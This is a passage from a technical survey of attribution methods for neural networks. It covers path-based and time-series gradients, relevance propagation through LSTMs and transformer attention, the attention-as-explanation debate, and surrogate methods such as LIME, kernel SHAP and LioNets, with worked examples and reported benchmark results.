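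Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three language models and three sets of film reviews, and report better results than existing gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. With the small model DistilBERT on one of the sets, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Removing the top-scoring 20% of words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.310, compared with 0.248 for Integrated Gradients and 0.112 for gradient times input. In the exception, the distance fell from 0.708 to 0.484, but the effect of removing the top words also fell, from 0.226 to 0.198, so staying closer to words does not always produce a better ranking.

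Sinha Roy and Kundu first place evenly spaced points on the straight line and then look for an anchor near each one. In their DistilBERT test on the same reviews, this raised the effect of removal from 0.301 to 0.389. They also changed the reference from the padding token to the mask token, so the new path may not account for the whole increase. Both methods are still rough approximations. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output of 30% to 110% for Sanyal and Ren's method and 15% to 31% for their own, which is also slower.

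A path made entirely of real words can still pass through sentences nobody would write, such as "A film were quite nice." *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises the same problem for genetic data, where each position can hold a valid value even though nobody has that combination. It proposes building the path from genotypes observed in people.

Models that generate text from left to right have no mask token to use as the reference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models also never learned to treat a zero vector or padding as missing information.

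This may help explain why Integrated Gradients did poorly in tests by Liu and colleagues, who replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros. They used six language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, which gave 12 comparisons. With 20 steps, Integrated Gradients clearly beat gradient times input in one comparison, clearly lost in six and was practically level in five. The best of Liu and colleagues' own scores, each computed with a single backward pass, significantly beat the stronger of the two methods in 10 of the 12. However, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models, found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. The extra passes therefore may not give a better explanation of a large language model.

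### Paths through a time series

With a reference of zero, each point on the straight path scales the whole series by a single factor, so halfway along, an electrocardiogram has its normal shape at half its height. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object that these scaled-down series may be unlike anything in the training data. They add that the path keeps all measurements in proportion, so it cannot show what happens when the pattern between them breaks. A different reference may not help. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that even a straight path between two possible states of a physical system may cross impossible ones.

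TIMING shrinks only some randomly chosen segments at each step and leaves the rest at their measured values:

$$\tilde{x}(\alpha)=\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x$$

Here $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that marks the measurements to shrink, and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. A measurement's score is its value times the average gradient over the steps in which it was shrinking. TIMING draws a new $M$ at each step instead of repeating the whole path for every $M$, so it needs only about 0.04 seconds per series, but the scores are no longer complete.

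Jang and colleagues tested TIMING on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They replaced the 50 highest-scoring measurements with zero, one after another, and added up the size of each change in the output. The total was 0.366 for TIMING and 0.342 for Integrated Gradients, with standard errors of 0.021. Shrinking random single points instead of segments gave up to 0.354, so about half of this small gain came from using segments. TIMING scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all six real datasets, by 1% on one and by 110% on another, a set of boiler sensor readings.

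Jang and colleagues devised the measure themselves, arguing that positive and negative effects cancel when a test removes many points at once. Their results also suggest that earlier studies underrated ordinary Integrated Gradients, which beat several newer methods designed for time series. On artificial data where the important points were known, however, TIMING scored only 0.434 for recovering them, while ContraLSP, which learns a mask, scored 0.851. Jang and colleagues reply that the network may not have relied on those points.

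### Fading gradients and shared information

In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early measurement is a long product that includes a factor for every later step:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 steps, so an early measurement gets a low score. That score is correct if the network no longer retains the measurement. But many recurrent networks control their memory with gates, units that open or close to keep or discard information. An early spike may have closed a gate so firmly that a slightly smaller spike would have had the same effect, although removing the spike would have changed the output. The spike then gets a low gradient score despite its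 influence, which is another case of the saturation problem.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, claims that comparing with a reference can handle such gates, but Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper still lists recurrent networks as an open question. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) changes the training instead. Its procedure masks inputs with small gradients and penalises the network if its output changes. The paper reports that this reduces the fading in recurrent networks, but it roughly tripled the time per training round for an image classifier. The procedure also produces a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

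Gradient scores can also mislead when neighbouring measurements are similar. Suppose a model responds to the slope of a curve, $10\,(x_t-x_{t-1})$, and the readings are 5.0 and then 5.1. Gradient times input gives −50 and 51, which a heatmap would show as two strong, opposite effects, although the output is only 1. Adding the scores over the segment gives the correct total. If a model instead uses only one of two nearly equal measurements, that measurement gets the whole score and its neighbour gets zero. The scores correctly describe the model, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that nothing important happened at the neighbouring moment.

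## Tracing relevance through recurrent and attention layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, works backwards from the output as gradient methods do, but it divides up the output's value instead of multiplying rates of change. Each type of layer needs its own rule for dividing up the value. The hardest case has been multiplication, which both gated recurrent networks and transformers depend on.

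### The basic rule

LRP starts by setting the relevance of the chosen output to its value, usually the raw score of a class. Suppose a unit computes $z_j=\sum_i z_i w_{ij}+b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$. Each unit $i$ below it receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to the sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An activation function has one input and one output, so it passes its relevance on unchanged. As with gradient scores, a word's score is the sum over its embedding vector. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) explains that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases and $\varepsilon$ absorb.

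Contributions that nearly cancel can produce extreme scores. If contributions of 3 and −2.9 enter a unit with a relevance of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the two inputs receive scores of 29.7 and −28.7. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 halves these scores, but it also halves their total, because $\varepsilon$ absorbs the rest.

### Gates in recurrent networks

The most common gated recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Besides the hidden state $h_t$, it keeps a cell state $c_t$ as a longer-lasting memory:

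$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have values between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory the network keeps, how much of the new content $g_t$ it adds and how much of the result it outputs. The network computes the gates and $g_t$ from the current word and the previous hidden state.

Each product therefore combines a gate with a signal. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give all the relevance of a product to the signal and none to the gate:

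$$R_{\text{signal}}=R_j,\qquad R_{\text{gate}}=0$$

Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and −1, so its value is 2, and a gate of 0.5 reduces the output to 1. If that output has a relevance of 1, the unit receives all of it and the gate receives none. The basic rule then gives the first input 3/2 of the unit's relevance, or 1.5, and the second input −1/2, or −0.5.

The gate still affects the result. With a gate of 0.1, the output would have been 0.2, and the layer above would have sent back correspondingly less relevance. Arras and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that the gate has already determined how much of the signal counts. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) adds that the inventors of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological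 agreement* (2018) cites earlier work suggesting that LRP performs poorly on LSTMs if gates also receive relevance.

However, a trained network may not use its gates as their inventors intended. If an early spike closes a gate, as in the example in the previous section, the rule assigns the spike no relevance for doing so. The spike can receive relevance only in another way, such as through its influence on the new content $g_t$. The rule therefore prevents gradients from fading along the memory but still leaves out the effects that inputs have through gates.

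Arras and colleagues tested the rule on an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They applied LRP and squared gradients to all 2,210 test sentences to find the words most typical of "very positive". The top ten words by squared gradient included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while LRP's included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous". Squared gradients are never negative, so they cannot separate words that favour a class from words that oppose it. A comparison with gradient times input, which has a sign, would have been a better test of the rule's value.

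Their heatmaps also showed that a negation's relevance depended on what followed it. For the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" received positive relevance before "funny" or "good" and negative relevance before "horrible" or "waste". This matches how a reader understands the sentences, though it does not establish how the network combined the words.

### Splitting off a phrase

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, studied such combinations with a method they call contextual decomposition. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits the hidden state at every step into two parts:

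$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is what the phrase contributes by itself, and $\gamma_t$ is everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. The output layer multiplies the final state by its weights $W$, so $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score and $W\gamma_T$ accounts for the rest. The calculation runs forward through the sentence:

1. Start with both parts at zero.
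2. At each word, separate the input of every gate, and of $g_t$, into terms from the current word, from $\beta_{t-1}$, from $\gamma_{t-1}$ and from the bias.
3. Work out how much each term adds to the gate's value, averaged over the orders in which the terms can be added. This is the same averaging that Shapley values use.
4. Multiply out the products in the cell state. A product goes to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one does and the other is a bias. All other products go to the rest.
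5. Split $\tanh(c_t)$ in the same way and multiply both parts by the output gate.

Take the gated unit from before, and suppose the phrase supplies 0.2 of the gate's 0.5 and the rest of the sentence 0.3. The phrase also supplies the 3 in the signal, and the rest supplies the −1. Multiplying out the output of 1 gives four products:

$$(0.2+0.3)(3-1)=0.6-0.2+0.9-0.3$$

Only the 0.6 comes from the phrase alone, so the phrase gets 0.6 and the rest gets 0.4. The LSTM rule for LRP would have given the phrase 1.5, because it ignores what set the gate.

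The two parts always add up to the network's output, but the interactions can be divided between them in different ways. The 0.9 in the example depends on both the phrase's signal and the other words' share of the gate, but the method assigns all of it to the rest. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) treats the method as an approximation that can misallocate credit between a phrase and its interactions. The phrase's part also depends on the other words, because step 5 multiplies it by an output gate that they affect. Murdoch and colleagues tried decomposing that gate too but found no improvement.

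Contextual decomposition was tested on LSTMs trained on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. One Yelp review contained "used to be my favorite", which is negative as a whole although "favorite" is a strongly positive word. The older methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and removing one word at a time, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

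To test how general this was, Murdoch and colleagues collected film reviews in which a passage making up one-third to two-thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole. Integrated Gradients scored 87% of the positive passages as negative. Murdoch and colleagues also measured how well each method separated positive passages from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, removal 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33.

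These results do not show that Integrated Gradients was wrong. A method that measures the effect of "favorite" in this particular review could reasonably give it a low score, because the network had already processed "used to be". The test suited contextual decomposition, which estimates what a phrase would contribute in isolation, because people had also labelled the passages in isolation.

The most informative experiment tested negation. Murdoch and colleagues searched the film reviews for short phrases that negate a negative word, such as "isn't a bad film", or a positive one, such as "isn't very interesting". From the score of each whole phrase they subtracted the scores of the negating word and of the words it negated, which left the effect of combining them. This effect differed clearly between the two kinds of phrase and was large compared with the interactions in other short phrases.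 The network had therefore learned more about negation than to add a fixed negative score for "not". Scoring by removing words instead gave a similar but weaker pattern, with many interactions near zero.

### Rules for attention

In a transformer, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares queries with keys to get raw scores, converts these into weights with the softmax function and uses the weights to mix the values:

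$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad O=AV$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. LRP needs a rule for each of three steps: the product $AV$, the softmax and the product $QK^\top$. CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights $A$ as constants, so it needs no rule for the softmax or $QK^\top$. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that this is the same rule used for LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal.

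*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also explains the attention weights, by splitting the relevance of each weight–value product equally between its two factors. Suppose a token attends to two words with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors have 2 and −1 in one coordinate. The output in that coordinate is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. If its relevance is also 1.4, CP-LRP assigns 1.6 and −0.2 to the values. AttnLRP assigns 0.8 and −0.1 to the values and the same amounts to the weights.

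The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. For raw scores $x_i$, weights $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{raw}}=x_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Raw scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The incoming relevance totals 0.7, so the first raw score receives 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 0.33, and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.37 goes to a bias term, so no word receives it. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by noting that a softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. The rule for products then splits the 0.33 equally between the query and the key.

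Transformers also contain normalization layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size or spread. Applying the same approach directly would lose about 99% of the relevance in these layers. AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on the language model LLaMA 2-7b. The model either classified film reviews or predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. They removed tokens in order from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means that the method ranked the tokens better. Attention rollout, one of the methods in the table, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

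| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The margins of error are about 0.05 for the reviews and 0.12 to 0.15 for Wikipedia, so AttnLRP's lead is clear for this model and test. The large advantage of Integrated Gradients over gradient times input is less certain, because Liu and colleagues found no such advantage on other language models.

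In a second test, models answered questions about a text, and Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer. With Mixtral 8x7b, it did in 96% of cases for AttnLRP and 50% for CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. The researchers treat this as a measure of plausibility, because a model may also use words outside the answer.

AttnLRP assigns relevance to units inside the network as well as to words. When the small model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant units was one that responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and amplified another unit associated with sweets, and the model's completion then placed ice bears in a candy store. This is only one example, but it is stronger evidence than a heatmap because they changed the units and observed the effect.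 A later section covers attribution graphs, which trace such internal steps in generated text.

### Successors and objections to AttnLRP

Some later work makes the method easier to run. Arras and colleagues (2025) show that software can compute both LRP and AttnLRP as gradient times input with a few altered derivatives. For example, when the gate in the gated unit is held constant at 0.5, the first input's contribution of 3 to the signal gets a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the same as before. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients, so developers should not have to write new code for every architecture.

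*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AttnLRP leaves out the positional part of the input. A transformer needs information about its tokens' positions to take their order into account. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, and others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. The paper's method, PA-LRP, assigns relevance to this information too. If an embedding contributes 1.5 and a position vector 0.5 to a coordinate with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. For rotations, PA-LRP collects the positional relevance separately in each layer.

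On LLaMA 3-8B, PA-LRP raised a perturbation-test score from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-word prediction. The gains are small and reported without margins of error. Bakish and colleagues also add up only the positive contributions, so the final scores cannot show which words counted against the output. This choice seems to matter a great deal. On film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, PA-LRP scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779, but PA-LRP fell to 0.759 without the separate, positive-only sums. The improvement may therefore not come from position information, even if that information is relevant.

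*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AttnLRP's rules themselves, because the scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rules split the 24 equally between the pair and $x_3$, then split the pair's 12 equally, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The softmax rule has a similar weakness. In the example with two words, adding 1 to both raw scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevance of the raw scores from 0.33 and 0 to 0.57 and −0.24.

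Sundararajan and colleagues made the same objection to DeepLIFT. The objection is stronger here, because multiplying three numbers in a different order is hardly a different way of reaching the result.

You et al. also used the language model BERT to compare the scores with the effect of removing each word separately. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. They attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its softmax rule, especially in the middle and later layers.

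However, removing words one at a time is a questionable standard, because it misses words that can stand in for each other. You and colleagues' own results illustrate this. When they also removed words cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, AttnLRP's ranking scored 0.83 on the short reviews, CP-LRP's 0.79 and the ranking from single removals 0.78. On the longer reviews, the three scored 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14. Neither version of LRP is clearly better on BERT, and both can rank words better than the single removals that You and colleagues used to judge them.

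The choice of rule may matter less in some networks. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced AttnLRP's rule with an alternative in part of a model that predicts how cells respond to interventions. The rankings under the two rules correlated at 0.999 in one analysis and 0.946 in another. But the paper chooses its rules separately for each model, so a user cannot assume that one set suits every transformer.

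Other papers apply AttnLRP to new tasks. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses it to find the parts of a prompt that influence the algorithms a language model writes. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes relevance while a model is generating, to reduce invented content. For time series, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies similar rules to forecasting models and averages the absolute scores over many inputs. The result is a global measure of which variables influence which others, so it doesn't explain any single forecast.

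The most recent language model in the direct comparisons is LLaMA 3, from 2024, which is old by now. LRP needs access to a network's weights and internal values, so outside researchers cannot check how well it works on the leading commercial models.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are much easier to obtain than relevance scores because the network computes them anyway. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like a finished explanation. In 2018, Murdoch and colleagues noted that researchers often cited attention weights as explanations but had never evaluated them.

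Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions on a range of language tasks. Their models were simple recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, not transformers, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also often found very different weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

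Different attention weights can give the same prediction. Suppose a recurrent network processes "The movie was very good." and its hidden states at "good" and at the full stop both represent a favourable value of 0.9. Attention could put nearly all its weight on either state, and the output would be 0.9 either way. Because the weights apply to hidden states, which can contain information about earlier words, a high weight on the full stop would not mean that the full stop made the review favourable.

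Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, questioned Jain and Wallace's method of producing alternative attention weights, which detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and adjusted them freely for each text. A network computes its weights for all texts with one set of parameters, so it may be unable to produce those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete new models to make similar predictions with different attention weights.

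Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a test of whether attention weights are useful outside their original model. The test fixes the weights and uses them in a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the original weights help this network more than alternative ones do, they contain information about which words matter for the task. The alternative weights did poorly on this test. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for interpretation, and that attention can be one possible explanation even if it isn't the only one.

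The experiments test different things. A low correlation between attention weights and gradients shows that the two measures disagree, but gradients can be wrong too, for example when the output has levelled off. Freely adjusting the weights shows that the output for one text depends little on how attention is distributed, but not that the network ignored its original weights. Retraining a model to use different attention shows that a task can be solved in more than one way, though each model's weights might still describe that model correctly. Success in the simple network shows that the weights contain information about the task, but not how the original model reached a particular output.

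*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a 2019 test in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of their scores and recorded how soon the decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone.

The LLaMA 2-7b results in the table above show the same pattern in a transformer. Attention rollout did worse than a random order on both tasks, but combining the attention weights with gradients made it competitive with LRP, and on Wikipedia it beat CP-LRP. An attention weight measures how much of a value vector the layer mixed in, but not whether that vector raised the output, lowered it or had no effect. The gradient helps to supply that information. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the layers between the attention layers.

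*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides in the original dispute relied mainly on experiments. In several later studies, the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Attention weights describe exactly one step of the computation. The evidence is against using them alone to score the words of a text, and it is stronger for large transformers than for the small recurrent models where the dispute began. Plots of attention over a time series call for the same caution. If the attention layer sits on top of a recurrent network, high attention at 3 p.m. falls on a hidden state that may carry information about a spike at noon.

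## Fitting a simple model near the input

Relevance propagation needs access to every layer of a network. LIME and kernel SHAP need only the network's outputs for altered inputs, to which they fit a simple surrogate model. This makes them the usual comparison for methods that use gradients or layers. LioNets, a related but model-specific method, makes its alterations inside the network.

### LIME on a two-word text

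LIME represents a text as a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that marks which of its words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues compute the scores in five steps:

1. Draw a random number of words to keep, then draw the words themselves. Repeat this for several thousand altered versions.
2. Run the network on each version $z$ and record the output for the class in question.
3. Give each version the weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original text and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
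4. Select at most $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets the least useful weights to zero.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ to the selected words by minimising the weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Take the text "not good" and a network that rates how favourable it is. Two words give four versions:

| Words present | Network's output | Equally weighted fit | Kernel SHAP |
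|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.2 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

If all four versions have equal weight, the best linear fit has an intercept of 0.625, a score of −0.45 for "not" and a score of 0.15 for "good". It misses every output by 0.125. Adding "not" lowers the output by 0.7 when "good" is present and by only 0.2 when it is absent. A linear model has only one score for "not", so more samples cannot reduce the error.

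LIME weights the versions unequally, which changes the scores here. With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, "not" scores −0.6 and "good" scores 0. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the scores approach −0.7 and −0.1. The same four outputs can therefore give "good" a positive, zero or negative score, depending on the weights. If the question is what deleting "good" from this text would do, −0.1 is correct, because the output would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

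Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the network on the sampled versions and showing the result to the user. The choice of measure affects how good that result looks. By the formula for surrogate fit given earlier, the equally weighted fit scores 0.875. But a surrogate that ignored both words and always gave the average output, 0.475, would score 0.775. The coefficient of determination takes this into account:

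$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average output. The value is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting $\bar f$. For "not good" it is about 0.78.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 as a way to estimate Shapley values for machine-learning models. For a text with a set $P$ of $n$ words, the Shapley value of word $p$ is

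$$\phi_p=\sum_{C\subseteq P\setminus\{p\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(C\cup\{p\})-f(C)\big]$$

where $f(C)$ is the output when only the words in $C$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $C$ come before $p$. In the example, "not" changes the output by −0.2 if it comes first and by −0.7 if it follows "good", so its value is −0.45. "Good" changes it by 0.4 or −0.1, which gives 0.15.

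Kernel SHAP obtains these values from a regression:

1. Run the network on the full text and on the text with every word absent, and require the surrogate to match both outputs exactly.
2. Choose other subsets of words, substitute the reference value for the absent ones and run the network on each.
3. Give a subset of $s$ words the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

4. Fit a linear model with these weights. Its coefficients are the Shapley values if the calculation used every subset, and estimates of them otherwise.

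For a text of six words, a subset of one or five words has a weight of 0.167, and a subset of three words has a weight of 0.028. So a version with five words deleted counts as much as a version with one deleted. LIME instead gives the most weight to the versions closest to the original.

The equally weighted fit gave the Shapley values only because the text had two words. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three particular words all occur and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but an equally weighted fit gives each word 1/4.

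The scores from kernel SHAP are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the full text and the empty one. In the example, this difference is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The surrogate matches these two outputs exactly but has larger errors on the one-word versions, missing both by 0.25. It therefore predicts the network's output for "good" alone less accurately than the equally weighted fit does.

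*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) describes LIME and SHAP as complementary. LIME roughly estimates how fast the output changes near the input, whereas SHAP divides up the difference between the input and a reference. SHAP also has faster versions for particular kinds of model, including one that uses DeepLIFT to approximate SHAP values for neural networks.

### What more samples can and cannot do

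Deleting words from a text of $n$ distinct words can produce only $2^n$ versions. Mollas and colleagues point out that a text of six words has 64, so a LIME run with 5,000 samples queries the network on the same 64 versions repeatedly. The extra samples even out chance differences in how often each version occurs, but they add no new information about the network. Software could instead query the network once for each version.

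Sixty-four outputs are plenty for estimating six scores and an intercept, though Mollas and colleagues present the limit of 64 as a weakness of LIME. A more serious restriction is that every version contains only words already in the text, so the sample provides no evidence about what would happen if "good" became "great", or if the writer had added "almost".

Long texts have too many versions to test them all. A text of twenty words has 1,048,576, so software has to sample subsets or orders. Even a single order produces scores with the correct total. Adding "not" first gives "not" a score of −0.2 and "good" a score of −0.1, while adding "good" first gives them −0.7 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to −0.3 even though the sign of the score for "good" changes, so a correct total doesn't show whether the software has drawn enough samples.

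### LioNets

LioNets creates its altered versions in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. The network has by then turned the text into a list of numbers from which it can compute the answer in one step. A second network, the decoder, turns such lists back into texts. For a penultimate layer with $L$ numbers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and store its representation in the penultimate layer.
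2. Change one number at a time by adding random noise. Do this three times per number, with noise as large as that number's standard deviation in the training data, half as large and twice as large. This gives $3L$ neighbours.
3. If the neighbourhood needs more, add weak noise to several randomly chosen numbers at once. Mollas and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 neighbours. In both steps, cut off values that leave the range in the training data.
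4. Use the decoder to convert every neighbour into a text or time series.
5. Run the network on these decoded inputs and record the outputs.
6. Fit a linear surrogate to the decoded inputs and outputs by ridge regression, giving more weight to neighbours closer to the original in the penultimate layer.

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_i w_i\big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\beta^\top x_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

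The vector $\beta$ contains the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression shrinks weights but, unlike the lasso, usually sets none of them to zero, so the explanation includes every word.

Neighbours can be sampled in the hidden layer instead of the input because inputs that look different may have nearly the same hidden representation. Mollas and colleagues show this on a toy network with six inputs. One of LIME's neighbours lay at a distance of 0.38 from the original input, but in the penultimate layer the two differed by 0.01 in one number out of four. Sampling in that layer spreads the neighbours more evenly over the network's representations. This argument has a limit, which they partly concede, because a neighbour that leaves the representation unchanged still shows which input changes have no effect on the output.

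The pseudocode centres the noise on each number's training average instead of on zero, so if that average is large, the neighbours lie mostly to one side of the input. In a 2022 revision, Mollas and colleagues describe the process as deterministic, but this can be true only if the user fixes the random seed.

### Counterfactual words and the decoder

The decoded texts can contain words that are not in the original. The surrogate assigns weights to these words too, and Mollas and colleagues call them counterfactual words. LIME cannot produce them because it only deletes words from the original text.

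A hate-speech classifier gave one comment a 46.5% probability of being hate speech. LioNets suggested that the word "muslims" would raise it, and when Mollas and colleagues replaced an unknown word with "muslims", the probability rose to 62.0%. This could show a developer that the name of a religious group is enough to push a comment over the 50% line. The changes were much smaller for a spam message, where adding "teach" raised the probability of spam from 10.27% to 10.29% and adding "this" lowered it to 10.23%. These two words are hardly counterfactuals in the sense used here, since neither comes near changing the label. The next section covers methods that search directly for an edit that would change it.

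This method depends on the decoder. The penultimate layer keeps what the network needs for its answer and may discard the rest, so the decoder may reconstruct the text incorrectly. In one test message, it dropped "each", "even", "never" and "reason" and inserted "for", "it" and "the". If it also omits "never" from the altered versions, the surrogate has no data for scoring that word. Decoded words may also appear and disappear together, in which case ridge regression divides the weight between them even if the network uses only one.

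Mollas and colleagues needed a lot of experimentation to build a good decoder when the network received word embeddings. For their first hate-speech experiment, they trained the decoder on the test comments as well as the training comments, so those results don't show how well it works on new text. In the 2022 revision, they added about 3,000 sentences from another dataset and checked whether the classifier treated original and decoded comments alike. The agreement was at least 99% on their measure, but a decoder can preserve the predicted label while changing the words that the explanation is supposed to score.

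### How well LioNets did

Mollas and colleagues tested LioNets on spam messages, hate speech and two tasks with simulated aircraft engines. In one engine task, a network decided whether an engine would soon need maintenance, and in the other it estimated the engine's remaining life. Each engine input had 700 measurements, from 14 sensors over 50 time steps.

Mollas and colleagues judged the scores with their own measure, Altruist. It changes one input unit and checks whether the output moves in the direction that the unit's score implies. If the output doesn't, the score is counted as untruthful. For the engines, Altruist tests the average score of each sensor, so there are 14 checks instead of 700. The table gives their 2021 results on held-out data. Lower values are better in every column. The surrogate error is the average gap between the surrogate's output and the network's.

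| Task | Surrogate error, LIME | Surrogate error, LioNets | Untruthful, LIME | Untruthful, LioNets | Untruthful, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.0130 | 0.000064 | 21.6% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.0260 | 0.0021 | 46.3% | 48.5% | not tested |
| Engine maintenance | 0.0651 | 0.0014 | 36.0% | 34.6% | 26.0% |
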